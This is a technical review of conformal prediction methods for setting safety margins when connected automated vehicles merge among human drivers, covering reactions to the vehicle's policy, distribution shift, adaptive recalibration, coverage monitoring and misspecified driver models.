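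In one simulated scene, a CAV entered just ahead of a circulating vehicle, which braked from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s. The human driver in the original recording had waited 5.4 s for that vehicle and two more. The circulating vehicle in the simulation was also a CAV, and Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic to future work.

Suppose a human drives the circulating vehicle at 8.8 m/s and is 1.39 s, or 12 m, from the merge point. The driver will arrive in 1.39 s without reacting, or in about 3.1 s if they brake at 6 m/s² to 3 m/s and hold that speed. The prediction error depends mainly on whether the driver brakes, and recordings contain few examples of drivers in this situation because people rarely enter so close ahead of someone. If only ten of 500 calibration drivers had faced such an entry, all ten could fall outside their intervals without reducing overall coverage below 90%. A CAV that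 routinely entered this way would put a driver in the same situation as those ten at every merge.

### Recalibrating after every change of policy

If the CAV's behaviour changes the data, engineers can collect new data after each change. They also need a margin for the next policy before anyone has driven with it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, calculate it by limiting how much other people's behaviour can change from one policy to the next:

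1. Start with an interval wide enough to be safe however people respond to the first policy.
2. Drive with the current policy and record how people move.
3. Calibrate a half-width Q on these recordings.
4. Choose the next policy and enlarge Q by the most that the change of policy could add to the prediction error.
5. Drive with the new policy and repeat from step 2.

Their intervals are distances around a predicted path, but the same reasoning applies to arrival times. Let u be the CAV's planned controls, such as its accelerations, and let ‖u′ − u‖ be the largest difference between two plans at any moment. The method assumes a constant β such that

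change in the person's trajectory ≤ β‖u′ − u‖.

The prediction error can't grow by more than the trajectory changes, so a safe half-width for the next round is

C_next = Q + β‖u_next − u‖.

Suppose Q is 1.0 s and a change of 1 m/s² in the CAV's acceleration can change a driver's arrival time by at most 0.6 s. If the new plan differs from the old one by at most 0.5 m/s², the margin grows by 0.3 s, so the earliest time the CAV can follow a driver predicted to arrive at 10.0 s moves from 13.5 s to 13.8 s.

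*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same principle to teams of cooperating robots. If an interval covers 90% of cases and a change of policy can increase any error by at most M, widening the interval by M ensures that it still covers at least 90% after the change.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for β from limits on how strongly the agents affect each other in one time step. For N steps it is

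β = (aA + b)(1 + c + c² + … + c^(N−1)).

A is the most that the CAV's position can change per unit change in its controls. The constants a and b limit how far a change in the CAV's position or controls can move the other person in one step, and c is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing displacement of that person. If c is above 1, β grows exponentially with N.

The formula gives a large β for their own simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The control input is the car's velocity, the pedestrian moves away from the car, and a run has 50 steps of 0.1 s. Even if the two never come closer than the required 0.8 m, A is 5, a is about 0.076, b is 0 and c is about 1.076, so β is about 190. Changing the car's velocity by 0.1 m/s would then require 19 m of extra margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be far too conservative and suggest estimating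 β from data instead.

The next margin depends on the next plan, which in turn depends on the margin. To solve for both, they assume that changing the half-width by one unit changes the plan by at most L. With κ = βL, the next half-width must satisfy

C_next ≥ Q + κ|C_next − C|.

If κ < 1, the smallest solution is (Q + κC)/(1 + κ) when the interval can shrink and (Q − κC)/(1 − κ) when it has to grow. In the example with two drivers, recalibration gave Q = 1.6 s after a round with C = 1.0 s. With κ = 0.25, the next half-width would be 1.8 s, which is 0.2 s more than Q to allow for further reactions.

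For κ < 1, the guarantee holds in every round, but the intervals may never settle. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that they settle if κ < 1/3 and there is a half-width that stays the same after the CAV drives with it and engineers recalibrate. Each round then multiplies the gap between the current half-width and that one by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 2/3 for κ = 0.25, apart from sampling error.

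The tests used 1,000 simulated runs per round and ε = 0.1. In the car and pedestrian simulation, the predictor was designed to leave out the pedestrian's reaction. With enlarged intervals, coverage stayed at or above the 90% target while the interval half-width shrank to about 0.78 m. With recalibration but no enlargement, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the interval had stabilised. A single calibration gave a half-width of about 0.54 m and coverage near zero.

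A second simulation, with one quadcopter flying among five others, is weaker evidence. The interval's half-width shrank from 8 m to about 1 m with coverage above 90%, but every method tested avoided all collisions, including those without enlargement. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute the lack of collisions to the other quadcopters, which had themselves learned to avoid collisions. They also set κ to 0.6, so their convergence theorem doesn't explain why the interval settled.

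The method would need a lot of driving on a real road. A car that merges ten times a day takes 100 days to collect 1,000 merges, and the method assumes that the car follows the same plan in each one, without replanning. The guarantee for each round also has only 95% confidence, because the calibration runs may be unrepresentative. If the calibrations are independent, the chance that all of them are good enough over 20 rounds is about 36%.

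Guaranteeing a smaller failure probability requires much more data. The calibration formula of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues requires about 1.5 million runs per round for ε = 0.001 at 95% confidence. Cherenson and Panagou use an exact binomial calculation, which reduces the minimum to 2,995 runs.

### Safe in every round or only at the end

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also alternate between driving and recalibrating, but they add no extra margin for the next reaction. Their guarantee applies once the process reaches a fixed point, where driving with the current margin produces data that lead to the same margin again. They prove that the process converges if the sensitivity of the margin to the data, multiplied by the sensitivity of the data to the margin, is less than 1. To avoid large jumps, they move only part of the way to each new margin.

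The tests used simulated vehicles crossing paths. In the tests with two vehicles, only one used calibrated margins, and the permitted failure probability was 15%. In the tests with three vehicles, all three did, and the permitted failure probability was 10%. The table shows how often vehicles were outside their predicted regions and how often they collided in each round.

| Round | Two vehicles, outside the region | Two vehicles, collisions | Three vehicles, outside the region | Three vehicles, collisions |
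|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0% | 40.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 12.3% | 2.5% | 11.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 0.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% |

The same kind of initial calibration gave a margin that was far too large with two vehicles and far too small with three, so engineers can't assume that ignoring drivers' reactions always shifts the margin in the same direction.

With two vehicles, the correction after round 1 went too far, and the collision rate rose to 6.5% in round 2. On a public road, these collisions would happen while the system was still learning its margin. With three vehicles, the margins seemed to settle by round 4, but they began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued the process, so they conclude that this fixed point is unstable. A second version, which also retrained the predictor in each round, did better, ending at 7.1% outside the region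 with no collisions.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues offer a guarantee for every round, which a vehicle on a public road needs. To use it, engineers must know β in advance and start with a very wide interval. Binny and Dixit's procedure runs without β, but they can't guarantee that it will converge with real drivers, or that the vehicle will be safe before it does.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the existing calibration data to account for a new policy, giving more weight to cases that are more common under that policy. But if the old policy never entered a roundabout 1.4 s ahead of another driver, the data contain no such cases to reweight.

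### Whether anyone can know the limit on human reactions

The constant β exists only if a small change in the CAV's behaviour always causes a correspondingly small change in the driver's. A driver who is deciding whether to yield may not respond this way. Suppose a driver yields and arrives at 11.5 s if the CAV is ahead at 50 m before the merging point, and otherwise speeds up and arrives at 9.5 s. If an extra 0.01 m/s² of acceleration puts the CAV just ahead, the arrival time changes by 2 s, so β must be at least 200 s per m/s². If 0.001 m/s² is enough, β must be at least 2,000, and since the extra acceleration needed can be arbitrarily small, no finite β works for every case.

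The CAV's own plan can jump in the same way. Suppose the earliest it can reach the merging point is 6.5 s. With μ = 10.0 s and C = 1.0 s, it has just enough time to go first. If the margin C rises by 0.01 s, it has to go second and arrive at 13.51 s, about 7 s later. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that L is finite for convex planning problems, in which any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. A merge isn't convex, because arriving at 6.5 s and at 13.5 s are both safe but arriving halfway between them isn't. Binny and Dixit similarly justify their assumption about the planner for constraints that vary "without abrupt switching".

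Estimating β from data doesn't solve this. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest trying several margins and taking the steepest change in behaviour between them. Under certain conditions this gives an upper limit on β with known confidence, but only if the slope has a finite maximum. The definition of β also compares the same person, with the same intentions, under two policies. A simulator can make this comparison by replaying a person with identical random inputs, but a real driver meets the CAV only once, under one policy.

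A weaker condition allows some drivers to switch. If no more than a share η of drivers change their arrival time by more than M seconds, an interval of half-width C + M has coverage of at least 1 − ε − η, however abruptly those drivers react. For 90% coverage when η = 0.04, engineers would calibrate C at ε = 0.06. A small change in the CAV's policy may make only a few drivers switch, because people switch at different points.

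But η is unknown until someone drives with the new policy, perhaps in a trial with a safety driver on board. For a target of ε = 0.001, η would have to be below one driver in a thousand. Even a small η can also make the calibrated margin jump. If 9% of drivers speed up and arrive 2 s early while everyone else arrives within 0.5 s of the prediction, a half-width of 0.5 s is enough for 90% coverage. If the share rises to 11%, the half-width has to be 2 s.

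### Predictions that depend on the CAV's plan

Engineers can also try to predict the reaction instead of only leaving a margin for it. An ego-conditioned predictor takes a candidate plan for the CAV as input and predicts how other drivers would respond. For the same human driver, it might predict an arrival time of 10.0 s if the CAV stays back and 11.5 s if the CAV moves ahead.

Most predictors don't take the automated vehicle's plan as an input. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks typically test predictions made without that plan, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a model predicts reactions. *INTERACT* (2026) says that accurate forecasting models still bring only marginal benefit to interactive planning, partly because they ignore the vehicle's plan.

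*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of conditioning in a simulated on-ramp merge. The planner generates many candidate plans and groups similar ones. For each group, a neural network trained on traffic data generates several possible responses by the surrounding drivers. The planner then weighs the risk of collision against progress. As each predicted future unfolds, it updates the probability that another driver will yield, so it can favour a plan that edges forward early and makes that driver's intention clearer.

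They ran each version 20 times, with simulated drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative:

| Predictions used by the planner | Collisions | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the CAV's plan | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Depend only on its previous plan | 25% | 7.8 s |
| Depend on each candidate plan, one response per driver | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Depend on each candidate plan, several responses with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s |
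| Depend on each candidate plan, several responses with updated probabilities | 0% | 8.3 s |

Planners that used the three simpler forms of conditioning had more collisions than a planner whose predictions ignored the CAV's plan. Mustafa and colleagues explain that these planners overestimated how likely other drivers were to yield. Conditioning treats the CAV as the leader and everyone else as followers, so the planner may predict that they will make way for the CAV.

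Recorded traffic can encourage this mistake. People often merge ahead of a driver who has already started to slow down, so a model trained on recordings may learn that drivers yield when someone merges ahead, even if the yielding came first. As with the choice among merging points, the planner makes the error worse because it tends to pick the plan for which the model most overestimates yielding.

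The full method did much better, but 20 runs are too few to establish that it is safe. With no collisions in 20 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the collision rate is 14%. The planner that ignored the CAV's plan had only two collisions, and if the two planners were equally safe, both collisions would happen with that planner about one time in four. The full method also groups similar plans on the assumption that drivers respond similarly to them, which fails if a driver switches behavior abruptly.

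Better predictions can still make calibration easier. If a driver reacts by arriving 1.5 s early and the predictor accounts for 1.2 s of this, the margin has to cover only the remaining 0.3 s. But Mustafa and colleagues don't calibrate their predictions or offer a coverage guarantee, and the remaining error still depends on which plans the CAV chooses. To calibrate such a predictor, engineers would need recordings of drivers responding to the CAV's planner, including its attempts to edge forward, and new recordings whenever the planner changed.

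## When traffic differs from the calibration data

Traffic can differ from the calibration data even if no driver reacts to the CAV. Bang and colleagues calibrated their intervals on German motorway recordings, but a vehicle that uses them may drive in another country, on a shorter ramp, in snow or among more trucks. They tested coverage on drivers from the same dataset, so the test could not measure the effect of such a change.

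In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argue that testing a model on a random part of the same data overstates how well it will perform. They cite researchers who built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks by the original procedure. The accuracy of published models still fell by 3–15% on one and by more than 11% on the other.

### New situations and new behaviour

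Let X be everything the system measures about a driver's situation, such as speeds, spacings and vehicle type. Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes but the distribution of arrival times for any given X stays the same. In the earlier example of cars and trucks, the shared half-width of 0.97 s covered 90% of vehicles when trucks made up 10% of traffic. If cars and trucks each drive as before but trucks make up 30% of traffic, as on a freight route, it covers only 81%.

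Drivers can also behave differently from the same starting speed and distance. Suppose a driver travelling at 20 m/s, 200 m from the merging point, usually arrives after 10.0 s on a dry road. In rain, the driver may slow down and arrive after 11.0 s.

Whether a change in traffic is pure covariate shift depends on what the system measures. If X includes a wet-road sensor and the calibration data include wet roads, rain only changes how often each situation occurs. Without the sensor, drivers seem to behave differently for no reason the system can detect. Cauchois and colleagues doubt that pure covariate shift is common in practice, particularly when unmeasured factors affect the outcome. A driver's attentiveness and intent are such factors.

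### How much coverage a shift can remove

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event A:

d = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P describe the calibration traffic and Q the traffic the CAV meets. Once the engineers have fixed C, "the error is at most C" is an event, so its probability can't differ by more than d:

Q(|τ − μ| ≤ C) ≥ P(|τ − μ| ≤ C) − d

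The probability on the right, averaged over calibration sets, is at least 1 − ε, so coverage in the new traffic is at least 1 − ε − d. Correia and Louizos (2025) give essentially this argument in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

With ε = 0.1 and d = 0.05, coverage may fall from 90% to 85%. This happens if, for example, one driver in twenty starts to drive in a way that never occurred in the recordings and, as a result, arrives outside the predicted interval instead of inside it. A claim of ε = 10⁻⁸ is much more fragile. If one driver in a million behaves in a new way, d can be 10⁻⁶ and the failure probability about a hundred times the stated one. Nobody could rule out a shift this small from samples. Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without knowing the two distributions' densities.

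The actual loss of coverage may be well below d. Raising the share of trucks from 10% to 30% gives d = 0.2, but coverage falls by only 9 percentage points. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) show in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the bound still holds if d is replaced by the distance between the distributions of prediction errors, which is never larger than d. In this example, with Gaussian errors, that distance is 0.097, close to the actual loss. They also note that a shift can raise coverage instead, for instance if drivers become more predictable, and that engineers can't tell which will happen without further assumptions.

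### Reweighting the old recordings

If only the mix of situations has changed, the old recordings contain the right drivers in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions by giving each calibration driver the weight

w(x) = (frequency of situation x in the new traffic) / (its frequency in the calibration data).

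The weights become shares that add up to 1:

p_i = w(X_i) / (w(X₁) + … + w(X_K) + w(x))

Here x is the situation of the driver whose arrival the CAV is predicting. Engineers assign that driver's share, w(x) divided by the same sum, to an infinite error, because the new error might exceed all the recorded ones. They then add up the calibration errors' shares in order, starting from the smallest error, until the total reaches 1 − ε. The error at that point is C. With equal weights, this is the usual rank formula.

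On the freight route, each truck gets a weight of 3 and each car a weight of 0.78. C rises from 0.97 s to about 1.47 s. This increase restores 90% coverage overall, but the larger C still covers only 67% of trucks.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary intervals had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial change in the inputs. The correct weights brought coverage back to 90.8%. Weights estimated by a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones gave 91.0% coverage.

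The classifier needed no outcomes from the new conditions. For a merge, roadside counts of trucks and cars could therefore supply the weights for a ramp where nobody has recorded trajectories, provided that only the vehicle mix has changed.

The guarantee fails if drivers in the new traffic behave differently from the recorded drivers in the same situation. It also fails if the new traffic includes situations missing from the recordings, such as snow, as it does with reweighting for a new CAV policy. Barber and colleagues add that a wrongly estimated ratio can reduce coverage even when there was no shift to correct.

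Unequal weights also leave less usable data. A common estimate of the effective sample size is

(w(X₁) + … + w(X_K))² / (w(X₁)² + … + w(X_K)²).

In the truck example, 500 drivers count as about 346. Guarantees for one particular calibration set can be much more conservative. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group becomes about 21 times as common as before. Any bound that scales with the largest weight then reduces the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of 21, so 500 drivers would count as about 24.

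When ε is small, the driver's own share of the total weight can exceed it, which makes the interval infinite. With 999 calibration drivers whose weights average 1 and ε = 0.001, the interval is infinite for every driver with a weight above 1. On the freight route, the CAV would have no usable interval for any truck until the calibration set reached about 3,000 vehicles.

### Giving recent drivers more weight

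Engineers often suspect that traffic has changed without being able to calculate how. Barber and colleagues let them choose the weights by judgement, between 0 and 1, as long as they do so before looking at the data. For independent drivers, the loss of coverage is then at most

2(w₁d₁ + … + w_Kd_K) / (1 + w₁ + … + w_K),

where d_i is the total variation distance between calibration driver i and the new driver. The factor of 2 makes this looser than the bound above, but here every calibration driver can come from a different distribution.

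Suppose the calibration set has 400 drivers from before a change in the road layout, with d = 0.1, and 100 from after it, with d = 0. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 16 points, to 74%. If the drivers from before the change get a weight of 0.1, coverage can fall by at most 5.7 points, to 84.3%.

This method tolerates changes in behaviour and in the mix of situations, and it keeps its full coverage if nothing has changed. In an experiment on Australian electricity data, its coverage stayed near 90% over a long period in which the coverage of ordinary intervals fell far below that.

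But the bound contains unknown distances, so engineers can't calculate it without assuming how large the change was. The weights also prevent ε from being smaller than 1/(1 + w₁ + … + w_K), which is 1/141, or 0.7%, in the example. If each driver's weight is instead 1% less than that of the next more recent driver, this minimum is about 1%, however long the recording continues. Setting all the weights to zero eliminates the loss of coverage, but only by making every interval infinite.

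### Adjusting the margin after every driver

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, don't try to describe the shift at all. Their method watches for misses and changes the failure probability used in the rank formula. If ε_t is the working value for driver t and ε is the target, the update is

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + γ(ε − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the driver arrived outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the method reacts. Gibbs and Candès use 0.005.

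Take the driver predicted to arrive at 10.0 s, with ε = 0.1, C = 1.0 s and 500 calibration errors. The driver arrives at 11.3 s, outside the interval. The working value becomes

0.1 + 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.0955,

and the planner uses the 454th smallest error instead of the 451st. With Gaussian errors, C grows to 1.013 s. The earliest time at which the CAV can follow a similar driver moves by about a hundredth of a second, and nine arrivals inside the interval cancel the change.

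Such small steps are too slow for a sudden change. Suppose heavy rain makes every error 28% larger, which lowers coverage from 90% to 80%. The working value has to fall from 0.1 to about 0.035 to restore 90%. If the CAV updates once per merge, recovering half of the lost coverage takes about 100 merges, or ten days for a car that merges ten times a day. By the time the margin settles, the CAV has had about 13 more misses than the target allows. The method hardly reacts to rain that lasts only an hour.

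With a larger step, the margin adjusts faster but becomes erratic. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push the working value below zero, and the interval becomes infinite.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. After T drivers, the observed miss rate differs from ε by at most

(max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With ε₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T. It places no limit on the miss rate over the first 181 merges, and it guarantees a miss rate within 1 percentage point of the target only after 18,100 merges, or about five years of driving. Gibbs and Candès show that the bound is close to the true worst case just after the start. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage as the weaker guarantee that is still possible when the shift is unknown and may be large and abrupt.

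Average coverage can also improve only because the intervals have become too wide to use. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.005, a single miss lowers the working value to −0.004. Each later driver raises it by only 0.000005, so the interval stays infinite for about 800 drivers. These drivers all count as covered, which brings the average back towards the target, but the CAV has no safe time to merge while they pass.

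Gibbs and Candès measured the coverage of adaptive intervals on daily data for 12 stocks, using windows of 500 trading days, and the intervals performed well on all 12. They show four stocks on which fixed intervals clearly failed, including one during the 2008 financial crisis. A missed stock prediction injures nobody, but a miss at a merge can cause a collision in the first hour of rain, and good coverage later doesn't make up for that.

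### A margin for any shift up to a limit

Robust calibration widens the interval in advance, so that it also covers the first driver after a change. Cauchois and colleagues assume a limit on how far the new distribution can be from the old one, as measured by a statistical divergence, and calculate the largest C that any distribution within the limit would require. This C is still one of the calibration errors, but at a higher rank. However, the divergences they use can't account for kinds of error that had zero probability in the calibration traffic.

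*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) allows for these as well. Its limit has the same form as the earlier one for drivers who react abruptly to a CAV. A share *d* may change in any way, while everyone else's error grows by at most *a* seconds. Apart from a small correction for the size of the calibration set, the robust margin is again *C* + *a*, with *C* calibrated for a failure probability of ε − *d*.

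With ε = 0.1, d = 0.05 and a = 0.2 s, the planner takes about the 477th smallest of 500 errors and adds 0.2 s to it. If C was 1.0 s and the errors are Gaussian, the robust margin is 1.39 s. If a driver is predicted to arrive at 10.0 s, the CAV behind can then arrive no earlier than 13.89 s, instead of 13.5 s.

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that this margin is no larger than the worst case requires. They also show that once d reaches ε, no finite margin is safe in general, because all the drivers who change could arrive arbitrarily late. For ε = 10⁻⁸, the method therefore requires that fewer than one driver in a hundred million change unpredictably.

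Both methods require someone to choose a limit. Cauchois and colleagues estimate plausible shifts from the variation within the data, and describe their approach as well motivated but heuristic. Recordings from ten German ramps could show how much ramps in Germany differ, but would give little idea of how drivers behave in another country.

Correia and Louizos instead use a distance that engineers can estimate from samples of errors. Their main bounds apply to the loss of coverage averaged over every ε from 0 to 1, so the loss at ε = 0.001 could be serious even if the average is small.

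### Generating data for new conditions

A robust margin can be smaller if the calibration data resemble the new traffic. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) produces such data with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. The vehicle measures one number that describes current conditions, such as traffic density. Given this number, the model generates prediction errors typical of those conditions, and the planner calibrates on them. Robust calibration still adds a margin for the difference between generated and real errors.

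The experiment used ORCA, a simulator of agents that avoid one another. An automated vehicle had to get past two others in a two-lane corridor, one of them approaching in its own lane. In the calibration data, the other vehicles' speeds ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. The ten test environments used speeds of 0.55 to 1.05 and moved the vehicles' destinations sideways in ten steps. Five of these environments supplied training data for the diffusion model, and the other five did not. The number describing each environment was the average sideways speed of the two vehicles during a short observation period.

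The target was 90% coverage of all predictions in a run together:

| Calibration | Result across the ten environments |
|---|---|
| Old data from one environment | Frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned only once |
| Generated data, no robust margin | Some violations when the vehicle planned only once |
| Generated data, robust margin estimated from test data | Coverage target met, almost no safety violations |
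| Generated data, robust margin from a theoretical bound | Coverage target met, almost no safety violations |

Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage had fallen, so a low collision rate in such a test doesn't show that the intervals are valid.

The test only covers new environments close to those the model had trained on. Four of the five lay between two training environments, and the fifth was one step outside the range. When no data exist for the current conditions, Rahaman and colleagues estimate the model's error from the most similar known conditions. That is reasonable for a traffic density between two recorded ones, but not for snow when none of the data were recorded in snow.

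The version with the theoretical bound also has a gap, because the planner treats a limit on the root-mean-square difference between generated and real errors as a limit on the largest difference. If 1% of drivers have errors 1 s larger than the generated ones and the rest match, the root-mean-square difference is only 0.1 s, and adding 0.1 s to the margin may not be enough for that 1%. The formula of Aolaritei and colleagues can fix this. If the root-mean-square difference is at most r, then no more than a fraction r²/a² of errors differ by more than a. With r = 0.1 s and a = 0.5 s, this fraction is 4%, so for 90% coverage the planner would calibrate at 94% and add 0.5 s.

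Computation time may be another obstacle. Planning alone took 42 ms per step. With the 500 to 1,000 generated samples needed for 90% coverage, a step took less than 0.5 s. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle moved in steps of 0.125 s. A smaller ε would need more samples, and the diffusion model would have to reproduce rare errors that its training data may not contain. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work.

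### Noticing that coverage has fallen

Each remedy can fail without any sign in the planner's output, so someone has to compare predicted and actual arrival times. If coverage falls from 90% to 80%, the expected number of misses in 100 independent merges rises from 10 to 20. An engineer who raises the alarm at 16 or more misses will detect the fall 87% of the time, with a 4% chance of a false alarm if coverage is still 90%. A car that merges ten times a day takes ten days to record 100 merges.

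Applying the same rule after every merge would produce more false alarms. Barber and colleagues mention sequential tests, which allow for repeated checks. A simple version starts a score at 1, doubles it after every miss and multiplies it by 8/9 after every arrival inside the interval. At 90% coverage, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. At 80% coverage, it reaches 20 after about 75 merges on average. During a long period of good coverage, the score falls towards zero, which would delay a later alarm. Engineers can reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but this causes more false alarms.

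Connected infrastructure shortens the time needed to detect a rise in the failure rate because a roadside coordinator can check its predictions for every human driver who passes. At 1,200 vehicles per hour with 40% CAVs, it can check 720 drivers an hour. The table shows roughly how many independent drivers it must check to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled failure rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

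| Failure rate | Drivers needed | One CAV, ten merges a day | One coordinator, 720 drivers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 100 | 10 days | 8 minutes |
| 0.001 to 0.002 | 12,000 | 3.3 years | 17 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 billion | 330,000 years | 190 years |

Drivers in the same queue tend to be early or late together, so these detection times are too short. If each queue of ten behaved like a single driver, the coordinator would need 83 minutes instead of 8 to detect a change. Most of the drivers it observes are not beside a merging CAV, so a change that affects only drivers beside one would also take longer to detect.

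Pooling data from several ramps can hide a local problem. If coverage falls to 80% at one ramp out of 20, the average across ramps drops only from 90% to 89.5%, and detecting that drop would take about 31,000 drivers. Keeping a separate score for each ramp is better. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 400 then limits the chance of a false alarm at any of the 20 ramps to 5%. Detecting the problem takes about 140 drivers at the affected ramp, or 12 minutes of traffic, if the drivers are independent.

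After an alarm, the coordinator can tell approaching CAVs to use a wider margin while it collects new calibration data. At 720 drivers an hour, collecting data on 500 drivers would take 42 minutes, and a rain shower may be over by then. A test based on misses also can't raise an alarm until some misses have occurred. If a sensor can measure the change, as with rain or traffic density, the coordinator could switch to a margin calibrated for the new conditions before the first CAV merges in them.

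## When the driver model is wrong

New recordings or a wider margin can correct for changes in traffic as long as the model can represent what drivers do. More observations reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, but if the model is misspecified, they only narrow the planner's estimate to the parameter values that fit least badly.

### A confident average of two behaviours

Suppose the same driver passes a merge every day. On half the days the driver yields to the merging car and arrives at 12 s, and on the other half closes the gap and arrives at 9 s. A model like that of Le and colleagues gives this driver a single time shift, and therefore a single typical arrival time, plus Gaussian noise. The Bayesian estimate of the typical arrival time is then 10.5 s, even though the driver never arrives at that time. If the noise has a fixed standard deviation of 0.3 s, the estimate's standard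 deviation after n days is 0.3/√n, which is 0.15 s after four days and 0.03 s after 100.

After 100 days, the 95% prediction interval runs from 9.9 to 11.1 s and contains none of the 100 arrivals. A CAV that goes second with the margin for ε = 0.05 arrives at 13.5 s, which leaves a gap of 1.5 s whenever the driver yields. If it goes first, at 7.5 s, the gap is 1.5 s whenever the driver closes up. In both cases, half of the merges fail instead of 5%.

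Estimating the noise from the data helps only partly. The standard deviation becomes 1.5 s and the CAV arrives at about 15.5 s, a second later than necessary. If the driver yields on only one day in ten, the same method has the CAV arrive at 13.3 s, and the gap is too small every time the driver yields.

A model that includes both behaviours can still fail if it assumes that each driver belongs permanently to one type. With noise of 0.3 s, one arrival at 9 s multiplies the odds of "always closes the gap" by about 5 × 10²¹, and one arrival at 12 s divides them by the same factor. After 51 days of closing the gap and 50 of yielding, the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to the driver never yielding.

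*CARGO* (2026), which coordinates merging in mixed traffic using learned models of how drivers respond, acknowledges that more samples don't remove this kind of bias. Conformal calibration would handle this driver well, because every error around 10.5 s is 1.5 s and the CAV would arrive at the correct 14.5 s. But it needs calibration data that contain both behaviours, and its margin doesn't adjust to what a driver is doing now.

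### Widening the forecast after a surprise

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, adjust the forecast during the encounter itself. They start from a standard model of human choice, in which the probability of an action u is

P(u) = exp(βQ(u)) / Σ exp(βQ(u′)).

Q(u) measures how well action u serves the person's assumed aim, and the sum runs over all available actions. If β = 0, every action is equally likely, and if β is large, the person almost always takes the one with the highest Q. Researchers usually interpret β as the person's rationality, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as confidence in the model, because someone who seems irrational may have an aim that the model leaves out.

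The planner keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observed action. Its forecast averages over the values, so it spreads out when low values become likely. Between observations, the planner moves the probabilities slightly back towards equal so that its estimate of β can change if the person's behaviour does.

Suppose a driver can hold speed, speed up or slow down, and the model assigns Q = 0 to holding speed and −0.5 to the alternatives. Speeding up then has a probability of 0.7% if β = 10 and 33% if β = 0.05. A planner that starts 90% confident in β = 10 drops to 15% after seeing the driver speed up once and to 0.4% after seeing it twice. Ignoring the drift back towards equal probabilities, the planner needs eight observations of steady speed to return to 90%. It loses confidence much faster than it regains it, which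 is safer than the reverse.

The planner can also update β together with other unknowns, such as whether a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks that predict how a whole scene will develop. Its safety filter becomes more cautious as the predicted state moves away from the one inferred from observation.

Fisac and colleagues tested their method on 48 walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past the walkers. When people walked around a coffee spill missing from the quadcopter's map, the adaptive planner nearly always kept a safe distance. It also reached its goal sooner than planners with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked to a destination that hadn't been given to the quadcopter, all three planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

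Walking people and a quadcopter limited to 0.25 m/s are very different from motorway traffic. The method also assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot. Its 1% limit on collision probability is optimistic because Fisac and colleagues approximate the risk of a whole plan by the highest risk at any one moment, which ignores how risks at different moments can add up. They argue that replanning compensates for this because the robot never has to commit to a plan, but a car near the end of a ramp does.

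### Trust in a model of drivers who react

If a model assumes that people ignore the CAV, a driver who makes room for it appears irrational, and trust falls just when the driver is cooperating. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game between a leader and a follower. A driver who follows chooses the best response to the CAV's plan, while a driver who leads expects the CAV to respond. The planner estimates the driver's role and the trust parameter β together.

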